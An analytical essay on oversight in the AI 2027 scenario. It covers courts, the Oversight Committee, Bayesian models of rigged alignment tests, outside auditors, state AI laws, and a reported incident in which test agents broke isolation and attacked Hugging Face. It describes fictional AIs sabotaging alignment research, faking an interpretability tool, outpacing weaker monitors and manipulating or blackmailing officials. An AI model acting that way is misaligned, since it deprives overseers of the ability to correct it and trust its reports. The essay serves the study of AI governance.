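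The government would appeal within hours. It chose not to seek an emergency suspension of Lin's injunction, but it would hardly show the same restraint if a judge shut down the country's most powerful AI. In 2025 the Supreme Court granted most of the administration's emergency requests to lift lower courts' orders, often within weeks. One brave judge could therefore stop Agent-4 for a few days, but several more judges would have to agree with her to keep it off through December.

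Whether the government would obey is uncertain. It followed Lin's preliminary injunction for more than five months, despite the President's fury at Anthropic. But in March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn around planes that were taking Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador, and the planes landed there anyway. The government denied that it had violated his order. A judge has few ways to undo something that happens that quickly. She could fine OpenBrain, or hold its executives in contempt and jail them, but the marshals who enforce her orders work for the Justice Department. She would also need someone to confirm that Agent-4 was really off, which would be easier if she ordered a building's power cut than if she ordered the company to stop certain programs.

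### Judges and their own AI tools

Judges have begun using AI themselves. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Alabama, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping," and described the experiment in an opinion. In 2025 two district judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including made-up quotations. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT for one ruling and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Having two opposing sides helped here too, because lawyers in those cases noticed the mistakes.

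In July 2025, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance that allows judges and their staff to use AI. The office warned them not to delegate core judicial work, such as deciding cases, and told them to check anything the AI produces. Individual courts can set their own rules. In August, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government.

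This falls far short of the cabinet's dependence on Agent-5. The scenario doesn't list judges among the people who can consult Agent-5 by December 2027, though they could use Agent-3-mini, which has been on sale since July. A judge who followed the guidance would probably still make her own decisions. But OpenBrain would have been using Agent-5 since November, and its lawyers could have it write their briefs and prepare their witnesses. The government's lawyers might soon do the same. Even a judge who banned AI from her office would then be reading Agent-5's arguments about whether to shut it down. Checking the citations, as the guidance recommends, wouldn't protect her, because they would all be correct.

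## The Oversight Committee and the evidence it is given

The Oversight Committee is the body best placed to stop OpenBrain, because it can end the use of Agent-4 by a simple vote, without passing a law or winning a case. A judge would hear from someone who opposed OpenBrain, and the Committee does too in October 2027, when the alignment researchers brief it on Agent-4. But by November, Agent-5 is arranging much of the evidence the Committee sees.

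### A committee created by contract

The Defense Department has been buying from OpenBrain since 2026 under an "other transaction" agreement. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that the White House establishes the Committee by amending this agreement. The agreement also has a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. The Committee that is supposed to restrain OpenBrain therefore depends on a contract meant to help the company work faster.

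*AI 2027* describes a "joint management committee" of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. The 6–4 vote implies ten voting members, but the story doesn't specify how many seats each side has or what happens in a tie, and these details could decide the outcome. If OpenBrain's leaders held five of the ten seats and voted together, they would need only one official's vote for a majority.

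A regulator created by statute, by contrast, can shut down a facility without giving its owner a vote. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. The reactors stayed off for about two years.

OpenBrain and the White House can rewrite the Oversight Committee's powers whenever they both want to. A power company can't negotiate away the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's powers, because they come from Congress. Nuclear commissioners also serve five-year terms and can't work for the companies they regulate, while OpenBrain's leaders sit on the Committee because they run the company. The officials on the Committee have even less protection than nuclear commissioners, whose fixed terms protect them less than they used to. President Trump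 fired one commissioner in June 2025 without giving a reason.

The nuclear regulator also keeps its own inspectors at the plants, while the Committee has no staff of its own in the story. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. Such a team would have given the Committee an estimate that didn't come from OpenBrain's CEO, as long as the team could work without OpenBrain's models.

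The contract does have the advantage of speed. The White House sets up the Committee within weeks of the leak, and Congress could not have created a new regulator by then.

### The vote that nobody reopens

In October, OpenBrain's executives and the less worried researchers argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead. They tell the Committee that the only ways to slow down and still keep the lead would be to sabotage the Chinese project, probably by bombing it, or to negotiate a last-minute treaty. Both seem extreme and unlikely. China's treaty offer in November removes one of the main arguments for keeping Agent-4, but in the story OpenBrain's leaders go straight to the President and nobody asks the Committee to vote again.

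Agent-5 arrives the same month. OpenBrain starts using it internally after "some debate on alignment and control issues," and *AI 2027* doesn't mention a vote. Although Agent-5 is very different from the system the Committee discussed, OpenBrain seems to need no new permission for it, unlike a nuclear company, which would need a new license to run a new kind of reactor.

Agent-5 then presents prototypes of what it could do with more freedom, from running power plants and datacenters to attacking Chinese networks. The Committee is jubilant, and Agent-5 gets more autonomy in all these areas, again without a vote. *AI 2027* attributes the decision to OpenBrain, so it isn't clear whether the Committee formally approves it or only welcomes it.

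In AI 2027, OpenBrain leaves its monitoring system in place. But Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less intelligent monitor. Agent-2, a model from the beginning of the year, therefore does most of the monitoring, and it can't keep up.

*AI 2027* says Agent-5's task is easy because the Committee decided "months ago" that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. "Months ago" is a slip, because the Committee was formed in October and so could have made that decision at most a few weeks before November. A few weeks without trouble are a poor reason to trust an AI, and several months would be little better, because Agent-4 has good reason to behave well after the safety team nearly caught it.

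### A test that always passes

Suppose the Committee thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Agent-5 is aligned, and then sees the result of a test that an aligned AI always passes and a misaligned one passes 1 percent of the time.

If Agent-5 passes, there are two possible explanations. Either it is aligned, which had a 60 percent chance, or it is misaligned and got lucky, which had a chance of 1 percent of 40 percent, or 0.4 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, compares the two:

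0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.01) = 0.993

The Committee is now 99.3 percent sure that Agent-5 is aligned. But if the test is broken and passes everything, a pass is just as likely from a misaligned AI as from an aligned one:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 1) = 0.60

In that case, the right answer is still 60 percent. The Committee cannot notice its mistake, because it sees the same result in both cases.

Agent-5's tool for reading an AI's internal activity gives false results only about Agent-5. People would normally check such a tool by trying it on models whose thoughts they already know. The tool would pass those checks, so running more of them would make the Committee more confident without making it better informed about Agent-5.

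The Committee could protect itself without being certain that the tool was rigged. It would only have to ask how likely a misaligned Agent-5 would be to rig the test, since an aligned one would have no reason to.

| Chance that a misaligned Agent-5 would rig the tests | Belief that it is aligned after one pass | After a very large number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
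| 50% | 74.8% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

The table assumes that an AI that rigs one test rigs them all. If the Committee thought there was an even chance that a misaligned Agent-5 would do this, the first passed test would raise the Committee's confidence that Agent-5 was aligned to 74.8 percent, and further passes could never raise it above 75 percent. Agent-5 produces reassuring evidence "with superhuman speed and polish," but a careful Committee would learn almost nothing from the second report that it hadn't learned from the first. To learn more, it would need evidence from a test that Agent-5 couldn't influence.

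### When the Committee knows who designed the test

A biased expert can gain from choosing which test to run, even when everyone knows what he is doing. The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance the defendant is guilty and will convict if it reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what to investigate, but the law requires him to report the full result.

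Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so an investigation that always revealed the truth would get the prosecutor 30 convictions. He does better with a less accurate one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

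The Committee could face a similar problem. Suppose it still starts out 60 percent sure that an AI is aligned, and will approve the AI only if it becomes at least 90 percent sure. Out of 30 such AIs, 18 would be aligned and 12 misaligned. A designer who wanted approval would choose a test that passed all 18 aligned AIs and 2 of the misaligned ones. An AI that passed would have an 18 in 20, or 90 percent, chance of being aligned, so the Committee would approve all 20. With a perfect test, it would approve only 18.

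That is a small gain, and it would be smaller with a stricter Committee. At a threshold of 99 percent, the designer would win less than 61 percent of the time. The two-in-three figure also covers both aligned and misaligned AIs. Agent-5 is misaligned, and only 2 of the 12 misaligned AIs pass, so it would fail five times in six if the Committee understood the test and saw the true result. Clever test design therefore can't explain its success in the scenario. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the designer can't distort or conceal the result, but Agent-5 does both.

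Concealment alone would not help Agent-5 much against a suspicious Committee. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli, 2025) considers a designer who can run experiments in private and withhold the results from someone who doesn't know how many she can run. Under certain conditions, she can do as well as a designer who reports everything. One condition is that the other side has a response she never prefers to the outcome she wants. The Committee has one, since it can switch the AI off. But hiding results can't raise her success rate above two in three if the Committee fully expects it, because the Committee's beliefs must still average out to the 60 percent it started with. In practice, the Committee should treat a missing result as a failed test.

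Falsified results are a bigger problem. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank that may publish an honest report or, under pressure, whatever the country's leader wants. A company deciding how much to invest can't tell which kind of report it is reading. If the Committee thought a misaligned Agent-5 had more than a one-in-six chance of rigging its own tests, no passing result could make the Committee 90 percent confident that Agent-5 was aligned, however impressive the test looked. It should refuse approval until it had evidence from another source.

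An estimate of one in six isn't paranoid, because the safety team told the company in September that Agent-4 seemed to be sabotaging alignment work, and Agent-4 designed Agent-5. The Committee's mistake is not taking the possibility of rigging seriously.

### Who has to prove what

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints, and recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA's managers objected that the data was inconsistent. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that hot gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75 degrees, which made temperature look less important. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, in which one told another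 to take off his engineering hat and put on his management one. They then reversed the company's advice without the engineers' agreement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that his side had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, although NASA normally made its contractors prove a launch was safe. OpenBrain's alignment researchers are in the same position in October 2027.

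The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who decided to launch didn't know about the original advice against it or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought they almost certainly would not have launched if they had known all the facts. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the Committee votes against the alignment researchers even after they brief it in person.

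In November the Committee is more like the NASA officials, because it no longer sees all the evidence. The statistician Edward Tufte argued that the engineers might have changed the decision to launch if they had shown how the O-rings performed on every flight, including those with no damage. Boisjoly and three co-authors rejected this account. If Tufte is right, the engineers' honest mistake in choosing data hid a pattern, and seeing it could have saved the crew. Agent-5 deliberately chooses the Committee's data to hide what the full evidence would show.

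The Committee could have shifted the burden of proof by changing its voting rule. If keeping Agent-4 in use had required seven votes out of ten, the 6–4 vote in favor would have fallen short, and Agent-4 would have been shut down. Requiring seven votes to shut it down would have made it harder to stop.

A stricter voting rule could also lead to better evidence. *Persuading Voters*, by Alonso and Câmara, studies a politician who designs a policy experiment to win a vote. Under simple majority rule, she can target the voters who are easiest to persuade, which may leave most voters worse off. Under some conditions, most voters would prefer a supermajority rule because it makes her provide a more informative experiment.

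Suppose six members of the Committee would approve an AI if they were 75 percent sure it was aligned, and the other four would insist on 95 percent. Under majority rule, a designer would need to persuade only the first six. With the same 60 percent starting point, the Committee would approve 80 percent of AIs, and one in four of those approved would be misaligned. If approval required seven votes, the designer would have to persuade at least one of the stricter members. The Committee would then approve 63 percent of AIs, and only one in twenty of those would be misaligned. This assumes that members see honest results, so the seven-vote rule wouldn't protect them from Agent-5's false tool. The rule would have helped most in October, when the Committee could still hear from people who had found the evidence themselves.

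### The OpenAI board in 2023

Even if the Committee had voted to stop Agent-4, it would have had to enforce its decision. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal authority to do this, but more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had removed him had lost their seats.

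The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman wasn't a clear test of whether a board can act as a safety check. A law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. However, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors had the same problem as the Committee, because they relied on information from the person they were supposed to supervise.

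*AI 2027* similarly compares OpenBrain's staff to the company's board of directors. By September 2027 the staff can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing. They are in charge on paper, but they depend on Agent-4 to tell them what is going on.

When employee protests save OpenBrain's CEO in October, the White House seems to face the same problem OpenAI's board did. This is a little surprising, because a government that wanted to overrule the employees would have had more leverage than the board had. OpenAI's employees could have rebuilt much of their work at Microsoft, but OpenBrain's can't take Agent-4 with them, and by then it does most of the research.

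### Two votes

In the slowdown ending, the Committee votes 6–4 the other way. It has the same memo and briefing, and no new evidence from the safety team, but two members vote differently because of public pressure and their own fear of misalignment.

This makes the leak and the subpoenas look more useful. The New York Times and Congress only had to make two more Committee members worry, not stop OpenBrain themselves. An official who expected to defend his vote at a Senate hearing might well have been one of the two.

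The six members who vote to slow down only have to think it's worth finding out whether Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory that its copies use to communicate. The copies then have to write to each other in English, and weaker models can read every message. The alignment team uses the lies it finds to train a lie detector. Companies had ignored earlier detectors because they raised so many false alarms.

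OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise. They isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. All the copies claim that the work is too complicated for humans, which is an easy story to agree on without communicating, but they contradict each other when pressed on details. Agent-4 can't coordinate the answers because no copy knows what the others have said. OpenBrain finally shuts Agent-4 down because of these contradictions.

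Because of the slowdown, OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent by December. Its next model, Safer-1, speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. The company recovers partly because the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival American projects and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. The committee members who wanted to keep Agent-4 were right that America would lose its lead by stopping, but wrong to think that keeping Agent-4 would protect that lead.

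Agent-4 might not have let any of this happen. In the race ending, its successor manipulates the Committee easily, so Agent-4 might have tried to influence the October vote or acted before OpenBrain could lock the memory. Perhaps it didn't because it was still much better at AI research than at office politics, or because the Committee met where it couldn't listen. The AI Futures Project seems to have had second thoughts about the shutdown. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the Project, lists it as one of two main points on which it departs from *AI 2027*.

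The close vote also makes the two endings of AI 2027 look equally likely, which was not the intention. The race ending was written first, as the more plausible continuation, and the other was an attempt to find the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point.

### A Committee that wins

After the slowdown, the Committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, among them the President. The full Committee must approve any change to the Spec. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the AIs must put the Committee's orders above those of any one leader. By 2028 this group, most of whose members are unelected, controls an AI much smarter than any human.

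The Committee knows that one of its members might try to seize power, so it lets all members, their staff and their AI assistants read the logs of every conversation with the most powerful models. This protects the members from each other, but it doesn't protect people outside the Committee, who can't see the logs.

During the 2028 campaign, the Vice President refers only vaguely to the Committee's existence when speaking to voters. His opponent argues that Congress should control the AI instead, and he replies that Congress would be much too slow. Footnote 48 also gives slowness as the reason Congress can't stop OpenBrain.

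Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the Committee to the "Conditioners" in an essay by C. S. Lewis, a small group with the power to decide what all later generations will be like. In the race ending, Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart have that role. In the slowdown ending, the Committee has it, and may eventually hand its power to Congress or keep it for good. *AI 2027* states that it recommends neither ending. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal would slow AI research and spread power across more companies and countries.

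The outside checks still have some influence over the Committee in 2028. Its members have to decide whether the President's party may use the Committee's AI, Safer-3, as a campaign adviser, and they agree to give both parties the same access. Some do this on principle, but they also know that a colleague could go to the press, and that Congress, the courts and the public would object if the Committee picked the winner of the election.

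## Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators

The Oversight Committee needs evidence beyond Agent-5's influence. The obvious people to provide it are outside OpenBrain, such as testers at a nonprofit or government institute, auditors, or regulators with their own experts. In *AI 2027*, these outsiders get access to only one model, for a week.

### A week with Agent-3-mini

In July 2027, OpenBrain gives Agent-3-mini to outside evaluators a week before putting it on sale. One evaluator gets an alarming bioweapons result after giving the model extra training on public data that OpenBrain had kept out of Agent-3's training. The government thinks terrorists who stole the model would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. OpenBrain releases it anyway, because the evaluators can report a danger but can't delay a launch. The only test the scenario describes measures what people could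 do with the model, so it wouldn't reveal whether the model had goals of its own.

Outside evaluators are also testing the wrong model. They have Agent-3-mini, a cheaper, less capable version of Agent-3, which OpenBrain has been using since March. Britain's AI Security Institute has no access to Agent-3 in the spring because OpenBrain counts only a public release as "deployment." In August the White House gives America's closest intelligence allies, including Britain, limited access to some isolated copies to build goodwill in case of a conflict, but Agent-4 arrives the next month. The European Union is also behind because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there.

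The US AI Safety Institute is better placed because it has people in the silo. But they work for a President who wants to win the race, and the scenario never shows them testing anything.

Nobody independent examines Agent-4 or Agent-5 in the race ending. Before OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, a safety case demonstrates that it would always refuse malicious requests. In a note to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that this safety case "is actually true!" But it covers only misuse by people, while the danger comes from Agent-5 itself. A regulator who checked the safety case carefully would therefore find no mistake and let the release go ahead.

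### Rules that wait for a release

Safety rules for products usually apply from the moment of sale, because until then a product can't hurt a customer. But an AI can do harm before it is sold. Agent-4, for example, never goes on sale, yet it runs OpenBrain's network security and designs its own successor.

OpenBrain also wants to keep its best models in-house for research, and it can cite their danger as a reason not to release them. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI safety researchers had long worried about models that speed up AI research inside a company, where people struggle to keep up with them. OpenBrain cites the same danger to justify telling the public less. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned in 2026 that the gap between real companies' internal and public models could also grow, which would give the leading company a great deal of power.

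The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish a report on a new model, with a summary of the catastrophic risks it has assessed, no later than the day it deploys the model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and letting outsiders evaluate it doesn't count. Agent-4 would never trigger this duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, defines "deploy" in almost the same way. California's SB 53 requires the same reports as New York's act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

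Agent-5 might trigger the duty to publish a report earlier than OpenBrain expects, because cabinet officials and members of Congress are third parties and start using it in December 2027, months before the public could buy it. But OpenBrain would write the report itself and could black out anything it thought would harm national security.

Proposals for federal rules have often had the same weakness. In June 2026, OpenAI suggested requiring a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI couldn't block a release under this plan, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests. That power is much stronger, but it wouldn't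 have stopped Agent-4 unless "deployment" included internal use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, does cover internal use.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Outside examiners of Agent-4 or Agent-5 would need access to the model that OpenBrain actually uses, including its internal activity and work records. They would also need tools that the model hadn't built, because Agent-5's false interpretability tool passes every check. They would have to be free to publish, or their findings would reach only the managers who had already ignored the safety team. Finally, someone who believed the findings would need the power to stop OpenBrain from using the model.

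Such an examination helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. From 2008 the company sold diesel cars in America with software that could recognize an official test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during the test and much less on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in a Jetta and a Passat and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation paid for the work, hoping to show that diesel cars could be clean. Both cars had passed tests in the laboratory of California's air regulator, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

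The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get a Jetta. They used their own instruments and published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after regulators refused to approve its next year's diesel models for sale. Without that refusal, the company might have kept blaming technical problems.

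Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the company it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf, because it didn't have enough engineers to check everything and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and many of the FAA officials responsible for the plane didn't understand the change. In 2018 and 2019, two MAX planes crashed after a faulty reading set off MCAS, killing 346 people. A panel of experts from ten aviation authorities later found that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it independently.

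In a 2016 company survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, 39 percent of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground the MAX. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software, but the agency let the planes keep flying. After the second crash, China grounded them within a day and the European Union within two, while the FAA took three.

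OpenBrain relies on its AIs, as the FAA relied on Boeing, because nobody else understands the product well enough. But OpenBrain's reliance is much greater. Some Boeing employees complained to the FAA or testified to Congress, while the AIs that monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to understand it or, in Agent-4's case, on its side.

The Volkswagen story is more encouraging, but Agent-5 is harder for outsiders to test. The public can't buy it in 2027, so nobody can test it unless OpenBrain agrees or a law forces it to. The Volkswagen researchers also knew what to measure, because nitrogen oxides have a legal limit and can be detected with an instrument. Khan notes that there is no agreed method for measuring how likely a company is to lose control of a model. An outsider might watch Agent-5 for months and see nothing wrong, whereas a Jetta pollutes on every ordinary trip.

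This makes September and October 2027 the best time for an outside examination. Agent-4 is careful, but it has already made mistakes. An independent laboratory with its own copy could add noise to the model, as OpenBrain did, and see whether its alignment work improved again. If it did, executives could no longer dismiss the result as a quirk of OpenBrain's testing. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers gain access to OpenBrain at that point and help expose Agent-4.

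### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested whether outsiders could examine a company's unreleased models after something had gone wrong. The agents responsible belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in its own security test, but Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

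OpenAI had the agents and their records but still took a week to connect the agents to an attack on another company. That is a bad sign for any rule that depends on developers to report their own incidents, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. These agents were also far less able to hide than Agent-4.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate, and on August 26 it published its findings alongside reports from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that might be misaligned. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to try to understand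 how the test's scoring worked.

This was a real outside investigation of an unreleased model, which never happens in the race ending. But the three researchers whose report Senator Hawley relied on had only six days, and they couldn't query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI decided whom to let in and what to show them, and the investigators had no power to make it change anything.

The evaluators were also at a disadvantage because they arrived after the intrusion. An investigation like this starts with a known victim and date and looks for the cause. If nobody had noticed the intrusion, METR would have had no reason to ask for the records.

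### What binds a company now

Some of the arrangements in the table below followed the attack, but Illinois and New York passed their laws before it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed its inquiry to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

| Arrangement | Binding? | Does it cover internal use? | When it takes effect | Can it stop a model? |
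|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Yes | Mostly not, unless the company also puts the model on the EU market | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Yes, in the EU market |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Partly, through risk plans, summaries and incident reports | January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Partly, as in New York, with a yearly audit | January 1, 2027; risk plans and audits from January 1, 2028 | No |
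| California's SB 813 | No, developers choose whether to take part | Only if a developer asks for it | January 1, 2027 | No |
| California's AB 1405 | Sets standards for auditors | Doesn't oblige a developer to have an audit | January 1, 2027, by default | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Probably, since they would work inside the company | Pledged in September 2026 | No |
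| White House accord | No | Depends on what the company lets its auditor see | Signed September 29, 2026 | No |
| FTC inquiry | The agency can compel companies to hand over records | It can ask for internal records | Under way | Only by winning a case or reaching a settlement |

The European Commission comes closest to having all four things on the list. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a company puts a model on that market. OpenBrain keeps its best models out of Europe, so the Commission would have no clear right to inspect Agent-4 in San Francisco. Banning the sale of Agent-4 in Europe wouldn't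 affect OpenBrain either, because it has no plans to sell the model.

New York and Illinois laws come closer to covering what happens inside OpenBrain. They require large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Developers must also submit a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. Three months is a long time at OpenBrain's pace. If it sent summaries at the end of August and November 2027, Agent-4 would first appear in the November summary, when Agent-5 would already be at work.

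The incident reports are more useful. Both states define critical safety incidents much as California does, and they give a developer 72 hours to report one after it knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that it has happened. California's deadline runs only from discovery, and OpenBrain could dispute that it had discovered an incident. It would be harder for OpenBrain to argue that its own researchers' memo gave it no grounds for a reasonable belief. If OpenBrain obeyed the law, Illinois officials could learn about Agent-4 in September 2027, several weeks before the New York Times reports on it.

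New York might not receive a report, because its act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Officials who did receive one could do little with it. In New York, it would go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office could share the report with other government bodies but couldn't order a shutdown. Both states keep these reports out of public records, so a journalist couldn't request one. The maximum penalty for hiding an incident is $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offense.

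Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, while California and New York only require them to describe how they use outside assessors, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. But the company chooses the auditor and can forbid it to copy documents or take notes. The company then publishes the report with its own redactions.

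The audit also covers only whether the company has followed the law and its own safety plan. The auditor doesn't have to examine the model. An auditor at OpenBrain might correctly find that the safety team had run every test in the plan, that managers had reviewed the results, and that the company had added more safety training in October.

California's two new laws are meant to create better auditors (CIO Dive reported the signing of both bills). SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "effectively super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. The scheme is voluntary, according to Senator McNerney's office, which wrote the bill. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The two laws may leave California with a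 good supply of qualified examiners, but OpenBrain wouldn't have to let any of them in.

Khan argues that the government could do this work itself, since only about five companies build the most advanced models. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on those companies for contracts, but they would depend on Congress for money. The Institute for Progress recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which is less than OpenBrain earns in a day.

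### Promises to let people in

Of everything in the table, embedded evaluators might help most with a model like Agent-4. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators wouldn't have to wait until a model was released or harmed someone. They might have seen the first odd results from Agent-4 in September 2027 and repeated the tests themselves.

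How much outside evaluators could do would depend on their terms of access. An evaluator who can see the internal model but needs the company's permission to publish is in much the same position as OpenBrain's alignment researchers. One who can go to a regulator or the press without permission is far more dangerous to a company with something to hide. After a year in the same office as the people they are checking, embedded evaluators may also adopt the company's view, as some of Boeing's reviewers may have. Replacing them regularly would help prevent this.

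But a pledge depends on the company's willingness to keep it. OpenBrain avoided formally breaking its promise to Britain's institute by deciding for itself what "deployment" meant.

The White House accord has similar limits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that President Trump called the accord "morally binding," but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump would choose the person to oversee it. In the scenario, that person would work for a President who had just turned down a pause.

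The FTC can legally compel a company to answer its inquiries, but it usually investigates whether a company has deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, and such cases often take years. It also became less independent when Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

OpenBrain might therefore reach the autumn of 2027 with several sets of safety rules to follow and still not have to show Agent-4 to anyone outside the company and the executive branch. Illinois's audits would be the next chance to change that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists their starting date as January 1, 2028. According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 is the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. Auditors who started in January would depend on OpenBrain for records, and the company would probably use Agent-5 to find them.

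## How a trusted adviser wins over the people who hold the checks

An auditor who uses Agent-5 to search OpenBrain's records gets her documents faster than ever before, but Agent-5 chooses which ones she sees. It can therefore influence her without bribes or threats. *AI 2027* describes five main ways Agent-5 wins over people with power, most of which honest assistants and lobbyists also use.

### The means and their traces

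| What Agent-5 does | What the check loses | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Gives excellent advice for hours a day | Independent judgment, because officials stop working things out without it | Usage records that look like those of any popular product |
| Plays down arguments that go against its interests | Information | A pattern across many conversations, perhaps without a false statement in any of them |
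| Arranges deals between politicians | Authority to compel, because people who have power agree not to use it | Two politicians who know about the deal, and sometimes a public vote |
| Helps its users beat rivals who refuse to use it | Independent judgment, because the people who still have it lose influence | Promotions and defeats that each have an ordinary explanation |
| Perhaps blackmails an official | Authority to compel | A victim who knows |

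Agent-5 still needs time, but it doesn't have to do anything to get it. While officials are busy with the opposition party, voters, jobs and China, nobody is examining Agent-5.

Agent-5 wins officials over mainly by giving good advice. In December 2027, a cabinet secretary with access to it has the equivalent of the best employee anyone has ever had, working at 100 times human speed. *AI 2027* predicts that losing it would soon feel like losing her laptop and her best friend at once. That gives her a personal reason to keep Agent-5 running, even if she has never thought about whether its safety tests are sound.

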